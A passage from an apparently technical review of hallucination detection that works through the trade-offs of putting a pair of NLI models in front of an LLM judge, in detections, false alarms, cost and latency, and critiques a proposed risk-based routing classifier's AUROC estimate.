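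The pair of NLI models is the only serious candidate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge has the 67% recall and 7% false positive rate that Sinha found for GPT-4o-mini, and the filter and the judge make their errors independently.

| | Answers the judge reads | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 40 | 66 |
| NLI filter, then judge | 592 | 37 | 38 |

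The filter loses three detections and prevents 28 false alarms, because both models must now flag an answer. In practice, the models' errors are unlikely to be independent. The filter will prevent fewer false alarms if the judge tends to flag the same correct answers as the NLI models, and it will lose fewer detections if both tend to miss the same hallucinations.

Whether the filter saves enough money to be worthwhile depends on the judge. At the price Liu and colleagues paid for gpt-6-sol, skipping 408 of 1,000 calls saves about $1.70. With pplx it saves between one and two cents, which wouldn't pay for maintaining the filter. Speed is a better reason to use it. A pair of small NLI models takes less than a tenth of a second, so about 40% of the answers could reach the user almost immediately, without the two-second wait for gpt-6-sol. The remaining 60% would arrive slightly later than without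 the filter.

Cherif instead proposes a classifier that sends low-risk questions to NLI and the others to methods that sample several answers. The estimated AUROC is 0.634, at 1.7 times lower cost than using self-evaluation for every question. But this estimate is the average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by how many questions each receives. Randomly assigning questions in the same proportions would produce the same estimate, so it is no evidence that the routing works.

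Based on the first row of the filter table, checks that need little compute may have a more modest use in catching software faults. Software sometimes attaches an answer to the wrong question, for example through a faulty cache, or retrieves a document about another customer's product. The swapped answers simulate this kind of fault, and Sinha's check caught nearly all of them without a false alarm.
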